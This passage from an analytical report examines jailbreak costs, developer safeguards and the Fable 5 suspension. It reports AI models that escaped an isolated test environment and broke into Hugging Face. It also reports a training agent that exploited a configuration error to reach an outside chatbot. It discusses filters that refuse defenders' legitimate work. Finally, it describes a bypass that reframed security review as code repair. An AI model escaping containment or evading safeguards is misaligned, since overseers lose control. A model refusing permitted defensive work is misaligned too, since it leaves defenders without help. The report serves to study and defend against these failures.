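Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 77% of the expert's jailbreaks worked on Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini the figures were 46% and under 2%. An equally experienced attacker would probably need only one or two designs to break either model, and so would pay less for queries than a random search costs.

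The figures of $58 and $278 come from dividing the total spent on a model by the number of jailbreaks found. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 that worked on Grok could be small variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, of the average cost of finding one reliable jailbreak:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before success

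The estimate assumes that an attacker tries each candidate (a jailbreak they haven't tested yet) on eight requests and continues testing it only if at least four succeed. Confirming that the candidate is reliable then takes 103 attempts. With that many attempts, the attacker has a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works 75% of the time and an 80% chance of accepting one that works 85% of the time. The estimate rises if the successful jailbreaks closely resemble one another, because the attacker then has fewer distinct ways to break the model.

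| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), emphasises that Grok and Gemini each cost under $300 to break, and gives $24 for Grok's weakest domain, cyber. These figures are average costs per jailbreak found. On the second estimate, Gemini costs more than $300 to break in every domain, and Grok is weakest on chemical weapons, not cyber.

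The estimated prices also depend on the attacker's assumed method. An attacker who skipped the eight-request test and fully checked every candidate would pay $719 to $954 to break Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 to break Gemini, excluding biology. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any particular price. The prices cover only the queries of an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. A real attacker would also have to build or obtain a similar toolkit, and might have to replace banned accounts.

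### When no jailbreak is found

The figure of $14,200 is a statistical lower limit, which Timm and colleagues calculated by converting a minimum number of attempts into dollars. If a share p of all candidates works, the chance that n random candidates all fail is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, for example, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of candidates work, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average.

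The lower limit depends on the number of candidates tried, so another 1,000 failures would have roughly doubled it without any change to the models. This is why Grok's biology safeguards have the same figure as Fable 5's, although the two models performed very differently elsewhere. The reported hundredfold difference in cost between the strongest and weakest models also compares a limit with an estimate, so the real difference could be larger.

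The $14,200 limit applies to the average cost of finding a jailbreak, so some lucky attackers will succeed for less. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker who spent a tenth of that would have about a 10% chance of finding one.

An attacker with a better method could pay much less. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, because running them across so many requests would have been too expensive. They say these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so the leaderboard omits the method most likely to break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

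The results for OpenAI's models show how much the method matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI had found one in six hours. At $200 an hour for an expert's time, AISI's jailbreak would have cost $1,200 in labour, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower limit. OpenAI's updates between the two tests may explain some of the difference. AISI also broke GPT-5.6 in every round before launch. Outside researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June, a month before FAR.AI tested it. Surviving 1,500 fixed attacks is good evidence that a model is protected against people who combine well-known techniques, but much weaker evidence that it is protected against experts who adapt.

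In biology, the automated grading may have hidden some successes. Human reviewers checked 600 jailbreak attempts and found that the graders missed about 24% of the successful ones overall and 33% in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

Some biology jailbreaks reached 75%, including ten expert-designed ones for the earlier Grok 4.3, so the graders must miss fewer successes for some jailbreaks than for others. Even so, strict grading may partly explain why the random search found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini. It probably doesn't explain the results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because people who checked 100 randomly chosen attempts on each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, found no successful jailbreaks.

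The graders also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 much less capable, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models improve. A developer therefore can't count on a jailbroken model's harmful answers being wrong.

Comparing results between testers is even harder because they define success differently. FAR.AI requires a jailbreak to work on 75% of requests in one domain, whereas Anthropic's public challenge required answers to all eight of its questions. Anthropic has pointed out that the field has no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. Without one, a company could make its safeguards look stronger by choosing a stricter definition of a "universal" jailbreak.

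### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which sets out what it thinks every leading model should withstand. Under version 1.0, developers should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably elicits practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. The standard covers both single techniques and combinations.

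Failing the standard is more informative than passing it. Timm and colleagues based it on defences that several developers already use and have described publicly, so a developer whose model fails could have done better with existing methods. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks the standard leaves out, such as those that adapt to the target.

Timm and colleagues recommend several safeguards:

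- The developer should monitor the model's written reasoning and internal activity, which may reveal that the model is about to comply even when its final answer is encoded.
- Separate filters should check requests and answers. They should be able to read common codes and consider the whole conversation.
- Training should teach the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, so that a user can't switch off its safety rules.
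- Testers should combine known jailbreaks, and turn each new one into a template for later tests.

Much of this is thorough reactive defence. The techniques are mostly public, so a developer can test against them before release. The requirement to withstand combinations makes the work partly proactive, because some combinations may never have been used before. Using templates is similar to how Peng and colleagues expanded one observed jailbreak into many variants, though here the developer uses the variants for testing.

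The leaderboard doesn't measure how many harmless requests a model refuses. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments might use the standard when choosing which AI systems to buy. If they did, they would need a separate limit on such refusals, or they could reward companies for blocking too much.

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as developers release new models, but on November 11, 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave the July results. These are best read as a comparison of four models that summer, because a new version can do better in one area and worse in another. Grok 4.5 resisted all the expert-designed jailbreaks in biology, ten of which had been universal against Grok 4.3, but in each of the other four domains it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

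### Kimi K3.1 Pro

FAR.AI's next major test showed that a model's responses to direct requests can be a misleading guide to the strength of its safeguards. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Moonshot's new model complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests made directly, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when they used one simple technique. The technique worked in every threat domain they tested, and an attacker could reuse it unchanged across requests.

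A buyer who tested the model only with direct requests would have thought it almost perfectly safe. The same was true of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused every direct request but failed completely against a public jailbreak. Refusing direct requests shows that the developer has done some safety training, but that training may still fail when somebody tries to get round it.

Moonshot also removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro, which limits the help an attacker can get from a jailbreak but not the chance that the jailbreak works. The removal does little to limit the model's knowledge of chemistry or biology.

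Running K3.1 Pro may cost more than breaking it. AsiaOne reports that the model belongs to a class with about 3 trillion parameters, so a private copy needs expensive hardware. An attacker could avoid buying that hardware by renting it or using a hosted service.

### Choosing the easiest model to break

If several models can give the same dangerous help, an attacker refused by one can try another, so the public is only as well protected as the cheapest model to break. Raising the cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 from $15,000 to $150,000 would make little difference to an attacker who could get what they needed from Grok for $102.

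The argument is weaker if the model that is easier to break is also less capable. In AISI and CAISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, according to NIST. The US models most capable at cyberattacks averaged 28.5 steps. K3's weak safeguards therefore gave attackers less capability than a stronger model could provide, and the safeguards on stronger models still restricted access to the rest.

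AISI describes the resulting delay as an "adaptation buffer". While only a few well-defended models have a dangerous ability, governments and companies can prepare for the time when other models have it too. How long the buffer lasts depends partly on how quickly other developers catch up, and partly on whether they protect their models when they do.

Weakly protected models can already help with demanding work. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for their tests and to help create the grading criteria. The model's work wasn't perfect, and they had experts review the more technical requests and revised some of them. But the model could presumably also help someone with worse intentions.

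Other developers could close much of the gap with existing methods. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI several layers of protection with ChatGPT Agent that July. By July 2026, both companies had published descriptions of their defences, but an attacker could still break a competitor's flagship model with a few hundred dollars of queries.

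## What developers report about running safeguards

Most evidence about how developers respond to jailbreaks comes from the companies themselves, because outside testers can measure how hard a model is to break but can't observe what its developer does afterwards. Anthropic described its procedures in detail when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI published an overview of its own in November 2026.

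### From the first alert to a tested fix

At OpenAI, an alert can come from automated monitoring, an employee or a user, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff then assess, investigate and contain the incident, and handle any external reporting.

Monitoring misses some jailbreaks, and a developer can't easily count them. Anthropic planned to estimate the number by running its monitoring on traffic from its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to attack the system and report what they find. If the monitors flagged 80 of 100 successful attacks there, Anthropic could guess that they miss at least a fifth elsewhere, because real attackers may do more to hide than people who expect a reward for reporting. Anthropic's 2025 report describes the plan but gives no results.

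Once Anthropic knows of a jailbreak, its staff decide how urgent it is. They consider whether the technique is public, how many questions it works on, how good the answers are, what each possible repair would cost and how much it would disturb legitimate users. (Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.)

A jailbreak that looks minor can still lead to a serious one, so a developer who sets aside reports of minor jailbreaks may leave attackers a starting point. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a system, built by government testers, that refined attacks automatically and turned a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

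To fix a reported jailbreak quickly, Anthropic can train a classifier on variants of it, as in *Rapid Response*. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts that red-teamers had written while trying to beat an earlier classifier. It trained on variants of the earlier half of the prompts, and the success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

The red-teamers had never faced the updated classifier, so they had no chance to work around it. The update also blocked more harmless material, and the rate of wrong blocks on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably correct this by adding harmless examples of advanced biology.

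A developer can check that its defences hold by replaying old attacks. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic replayed attacks that had got detailed answers past an early version of its classifiers. The system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1% of them, and the one Anthropic was about to release blocked 98.3%, so about three-quarters fewer got through. A replay can't show whether a small change would make an old attack work again. After OpenAI fixed jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, AISI still expected to find more like them.

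Anthropic's published response times are estimates and targets, not records of past incidents. Its safeguards report estimates that quick repairs often take 1 to 10 days, while *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published the same month, sets a target of days to weeks, depending on the threat. Neither document says how long jailbreaks typically go unnoticed.

A separate 30-day limit applies when Anthropic learns something that could seriously weaken its whole safety argument, such as universal jailbreaks becoming public more often than it expected. Its Responsible Scaling Officer must then investigate and take corrective action. Anthropic's expected limit is one exposed day in every 5 to 10, so a public universal jailbreak that stayed open for 30 days would use up the allowance for 150 to 300 days.

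Anthropic also counts some technical failures as exposure. If its output classifiers stop working and the model answers harmful requests, Anthropic treats the outage as somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is available.

### Paying people to report jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a bounty of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a system the company had not yet released. The jailbreak had to let people get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran the programme with HackerOne, which manages bug bounties, and continued it after releasing Opus 4. The company's safeguards report gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000 for bounties, with higher payments for jailbreaks that work on more questions and produce better answers.

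Anthropic calculated that its top reward is worth $520 an hour if a skilled attacker needs 50 hours, the average for the four people who answered every question in its public challenge. The hourly rate falls as defences improve and attacks take longer. One attack on a later Anthropic classifier took 100 hours, which would halve the rate to $260. A company that strengthens its safeguards may therefore have to raise its rewards to keep skilled people from working on something else or selling what they find. Anthropic planned to watch for jailbreaks selling for more than it pays, and listed higher rewards as a possible response.

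Anthropic said that the bounty and its other red-teaming had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had an effective remedy for each. It did not give the exact number or say how long each fix took. The rewards gave people little reason to report narrow jailbreaks.

For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has opened another HackerOne programme, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks. The announcement doesn't mention a reward.

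### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, covers misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the models. OpenAI had tightened its rules after a cybersecurity test in July, during which its models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The company combines four kinds of protection. It trains models to behave as intended, limits the files, tools and networks they can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions with classifiers, and monitors for behaviour that needs investigation. If one layer fails, the others should prevent or limit the damage. The balance changes as a model approaches release, as a Japanese news site explains in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026):

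| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees, in their ordinary work | Training, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers | Training, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before each new stage of deployment. During internal use, employees work behind the same cyber and biology classifiers that customers will have, so OpenAI can notice faults before release. Outside testers also examine the most capable models and their protections against misuse.

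OpenAI has reported its response times for one incident, although it involved a research model and was not a jailbreak. On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, and added blocks at two independent layers.

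A system called Control Room can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so, but it doesn't shorten the time people take to decide to give that instruction. Neither 日本時事新聞 nor EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports a comparable time for fixing a jailbreak in a released model.

When a safeguard fails, OpenAI investigates even if no one was harmed. Any employee can propose disclosing an incident, but the company decides what to make public. If staff disagree, its internal Safety Advisory Group makes the decision.

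### Suspending and reporting users

After releasing a model, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for people who misuse it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The reviewers can combine evidence from several accounts, which helps against attackers who split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts.

The penalties can increase with repeated abuse. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that when a user requests sexual material involving children, ChatGPT shows a warning and suspends the account for 24 hours, and that OpenAI may permanently remove repeat offenders. If the classifier was wrong, a short suspension harms the user less than a permanent ban would.

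OpenAI also reports some users to the police, and says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown. Readers can't tell how many cases involved a jailbreak, or how quickly OpenAI noticed the misuse. A higher total next quarter could mean that more people were misusing ChatGPT or that OpenAI had become better at catching them.

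A ban removes someone from only one company's service. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) reports that state-sponsored groups that lost access to leading companies' models moved their work to models they ran themselves.

### How far outsiders can check these reports

A company's report is good evidence of what it has promised and how its procedures are supposed to work. It is weaker evidence of how well those procedures work, because the company chooses the tests and decides which results to publish. Anthropic's public safeguards report sensibly leaves out business secrets and information that could help attackers, but this means readers can't check the detailed threat model behind the argument.

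Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6% of a public set of questions related to dangerous weapons, 72.3% of a virology test, and 100% of the requests from Anthropic's own trial in which people planned a biological attack. Anthropic says it never expected to block everything in the first two sets because they leave out the most dangerous questions. That explanation is reasonable, but the 100% result is hard to judge because outsiders can't read the requests from the trial.

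The system in a test may also differ from the one customers use. Anthropic warned that its public challenge used larger classifiers than it planned to deploy, and that the deployed ones would have to produce fewer false positives. Both changes could make the deployed system easier to break. Reports also go out of date. Anthropic published a Risk Report on August 14, 2026, that covered its models only up to July 15, and the response times above are from May 2025.

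Independent evaluators inside a company could check much more. Anthropic has given several outside organisations "employee-like access", including the AI evaluator METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). With access to the right records, they could compare the date staff learned of each jailbreak with the date the fix went live. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the law should require such evaluators. He also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

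### Limiting who gets full capability

Restricting access is a proactive defence because it doesn't require the developer to predict how an attacker will word a request. Under the rules Anthropic published in 2025, an organisation could apply for an exemption from some of the classifiers if its legitimate work required one. Applicants needed an existing relationship with Anthropic, which checked that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed the usage policy. Anthropic continued to monitor exempt users and could turn the classifiers back on.

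OpenAI has taken a similar approach. In December 2025, it announced tiered access and warned that its coming models could help with serious cyberattacks, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025). It now offers stronger capabilities to vetted cyber defenders through a programme called Daybreak and to vetted life scientists through a model called Rosalind.

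Anthropic has gone further by making two versions of one model. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes Mythos 5 as the public model, Fable 5, without the strict safeguards. Vetting the users of Mythos 5 would therefore do little to protect the public if a jailbreak fully defeated Fable 5's safeguards, because anyone could then get much the same help from Fable 5.

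A developer can also pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic did with some requests when it launched Fable 5. A legitimate user who is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, so false alarms do less harm. An attacker whose request is flagged gets help only from the weaker model, but a jailbreak that the classifier misses still reaches the stronger one.

Delaying a release is the strictest form of access control. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety standards.

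### Anthropic's pause on general release

In his essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches. As Johnson quotes him, the pause will last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This condition sets no date and no test for the classifiers, so outsiders can't judge how close Anthropic is to meeting it. As worded, the pause covers only general release, so Anthropic still seems free to offer new models to selected customers.

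The essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, to improve its security and alignment. Ortutay reports on this delay, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, leads with the release pause. Johnson's article treats the two decisions as one. Only the release pause depends on the misuse classifiers, so Anthropic could end the training delay in January and still keep its new models from the public.

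The public can't jailbreak a model that Anthropic hasn't released, so the pause gives better protection than any filter could, but it also denies legitimate users the model's help. Anthropic's admission that its classifiers weren't good enough is more convincing than a favourable test result would be, because it reflects badly on the company's own product. But appearing cautious may also have commercial value. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% after the essay appeared.

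Amodei said that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others would follow.

Critics object mainly to Anthropic's wider strategy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems. But he considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and argues that its efforts to lead the field push other companies to build more powerful AI faster. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Pausing public releases doesn't answer these critics, because Anthropic can keep developing more capable models during a pause. Amodei replies that halting development would be neither feasible nor desirable,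 partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Defenders who can't get help

Strict filters also block people who protect computer systems. Bianco, writing for Cisco's security research group Talos, calls this the "safety penalty". An analyst who asks a model to decode malicious software during an attack may be refused and have to do the work by hand.

After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face's staff asked their usual cloud model to help investigate, but it refused. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions, which delayed their response. Bianco notes that most organisations don't have the expertise to switch so quickly, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse them.

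Even a fairly accurate filter can interrupt a long investigation. If it has an independent 2% chance of wrongly blocking each request, an analyst who makes 30 requests has about a 45% chance of at least one refusal.

Anthropic's explanation is that attackers and defenders often make the same requests. What separates them is who is asking and whether they have permission, which a classifier usually can't verify. Anthropic therefore sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 by risk:

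| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Making ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, testing a network by attacking it | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
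| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to an attack | Allow, although some wrong blocks will occur |

By this standard, refusing to analyse malicious software is a mistake, but Anthropic knowingly accepted mistakes of this kind when it made Fable 5's filters so cautious.

Anthropic's rule for finding software flaws partly addresses Bianco's point about attackers' alternatives. Anthropic tries to block searches only for flaws that other widely available models can't find. Blocking searches for other flaws would hinder defenders without stopping attackers, who could use another model. But the rule also prevents most defenders from using Fable 5 to find and fix the most obscure flaws before an attacker finds them.

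OpenAI agrees that defenders need powerful models quickly. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. OpenAI wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities become widely available to attackers. Daybreak is one way to give vetted defenders that help without offering it to everyone.

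Bianco probably overstates how easily attackers can do without the leading models. In AISI and CAISI's simulated network attack, the weakly guarded Kimi K3 made much less progress than the most capable US models. But vetted access doesn't fully answer his complaint, because an organisation that discovers an attack at night can't wait for approval. Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse legitimate work and to have another model ready.

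## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic, government officials and outside experts then argued in public about how serious the jailbreak was, which left an unusually full record of the attack and the response to it.

### Preparation and release

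Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic intended Fable 5 for the general public, so its safeguards had to stop people from using the model's hacking skills, which the company considers better than those of all but the best human experts. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

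The US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), though they did find lesser ones. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's model card as reporting that AISI developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic evidently didn't count this jailbreak as universal, so how reassuring its claim is depends on how it defines "universal".

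When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, it said that people would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to develop, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. To allow this monitoring, it required customers' data to be kept for 30 days, which some customers disliked.

### The safety margin

No classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin.

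To illustrate the margin with invented numbers, suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100. A request for a working attack program scores 90, and a disguise lowers the score to 70. The disguised request gets through if blocking starts at 80, but not if it starts at 50. With the lower threshold, the same disguise works only on requests that originally scored between 50 and 70, most of which are harmless anyway. However, the classifier also blocks every honest request that scores between 50 and 80.

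Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The system passed blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that security workers still joked on launch day about basic defensive tasks the model wouldn't do.

A larger margin also gives people more minor jailbreaks to find, because users might trick the model into answering any harmless request that the classifier blocks. The security vendor 0DIN (2026) counted 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, in a test that the suspension cut short. The fall is encouraging, but a jailbreak count is a poor measure of danger unless it also records what each jailbreak obtained.

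### The first claim of a bypass

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny used several AI agents to prompt the model and posted screenshots of its answers about subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives.

Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also said that Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers, which provide the main protection against the most dangerous requests. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

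If Anthropic read the screenshots correctly, the layered defences worked as they should. But the company was judging its own product and using "jailbreak" in a narrow sense. Someone who gets round a model's trained refusals has defeated one safeguard, even if another still blocks the most harmful answers.

### The order of June 12

The government acted on a different report. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and partner, had got Fable 5 to find software flaws despite its safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday, June 11.

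On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placing both models under export controls.

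The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute, and the script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m. CNAS says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

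The next day, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that he had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the problem. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials hadn't given the company any details and that it had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

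The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. A Reuters story carried by teiss reports that officials saw a risk that the models could reach foreign military intelligence. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the Fable jailbreak.

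### How serious the bypass was

Katie Moussouris's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the fullest public description of the Amazon research. Moussouris runs a security company, created Microsoft's first bug bounty and appears to have been the only outside expert to read the researchers' paper. She got the paper from Anthropic, which she says is not paying her.

The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the work as ordinary repair. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day.

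Anthropic accepted that the researchers had got past a safeguard, but called the bypass minor. In its view, the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work that the classifiers were blocking as part of the safety margin. To support this, it gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

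This is good evidence that nobody gained a new hacking ability from the answers in the report, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. The flaws were publicly known or planted for the test, whereas Anthropic's safeguards are supposed to prevent Fable 5 from finding obscure flaws that other models miss. A more informative test would have used the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

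The exploit code is also a reason to doubt the description of the bypass as minor. Anthropic's first statement, on June 12, mentioned only the discovery of flaws, and the company disclosed the exploit on June 30. Its rules for Fable 5 list exploit development as a high-risk activity that the classifiers should block. Moussouris's description of the scripts as tests for repairs may also be accurate, since code that triggers a flaw can show either that an attack works or that a repair has failed.

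Officials were more worried about what the technique might unlock. Fortune (2026) reports that they rejected Anthropic's comparison with other models and maintained that the bypass gave access to dangerous cyber capabilities. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* adds that the National Security Agency (NSA) examined the findings and concluded that users could remove the guardrails. If that was true of all the guardrails, a test on a few easy flaws would greatly understate the danger. But Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

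### Whether guardrails can be unbreakable

Sacks described a limited demand, that Anthropic fix one reported jailbreak or withdraw the model. Other comments from the administration implied a much stricter standard. One official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. By that standard no developer could release anything, because each of them knows that its models can be jailbroken. (Anthropic says that the government had explicitly approved the release.)

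Axios said one option was to make the models impossible to jailbreak, but noted that this might not be achievable. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz answered that this wasn't an option, because people can jailbreak any model. He also thought Fable 5 had worked as intended when it fixed the code.

CNAS agrees that every model is vulnerable in principle. A model learns from examples where to draw the line between answering and refusing, and no set of examples can fix that line correctly for every possible request. This argument is less formal than the impossibility theorems covered earlier, but AISI's record of breaking every system it tested supports it. CNAS still thinks developers can make attacks very difficult, and it wants governments to respond to each jailbreak according to how dangerous it is.

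Moussouris's objection would apply even if a perfect filter were possible. The same request to repair code can come from a defender or an attacker, so a filter that always stopped the attacker would also stop the defender. She argued that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse at defence.

Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter on June 15 asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop, they wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They also pointed out that the order didn't cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar abilities. Most of the signatories hadn't read the Amazon paper, so the letter is better evidence about what rival models can do than about the jailbreak.

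None of this proves Anthropic was right to release the model. If an ability is dangerous enough and no guardrail can reliably contain it, a developer can restrict access to the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The government could reasonably have asked what resources an attacker would need for a serious jailbreak of Fable 5, and how much harm it would allow. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some models may need export controls, told CyberScoop that such decisions require clear rules and consistent standards. Anthropic likewise said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

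### The fix and the return

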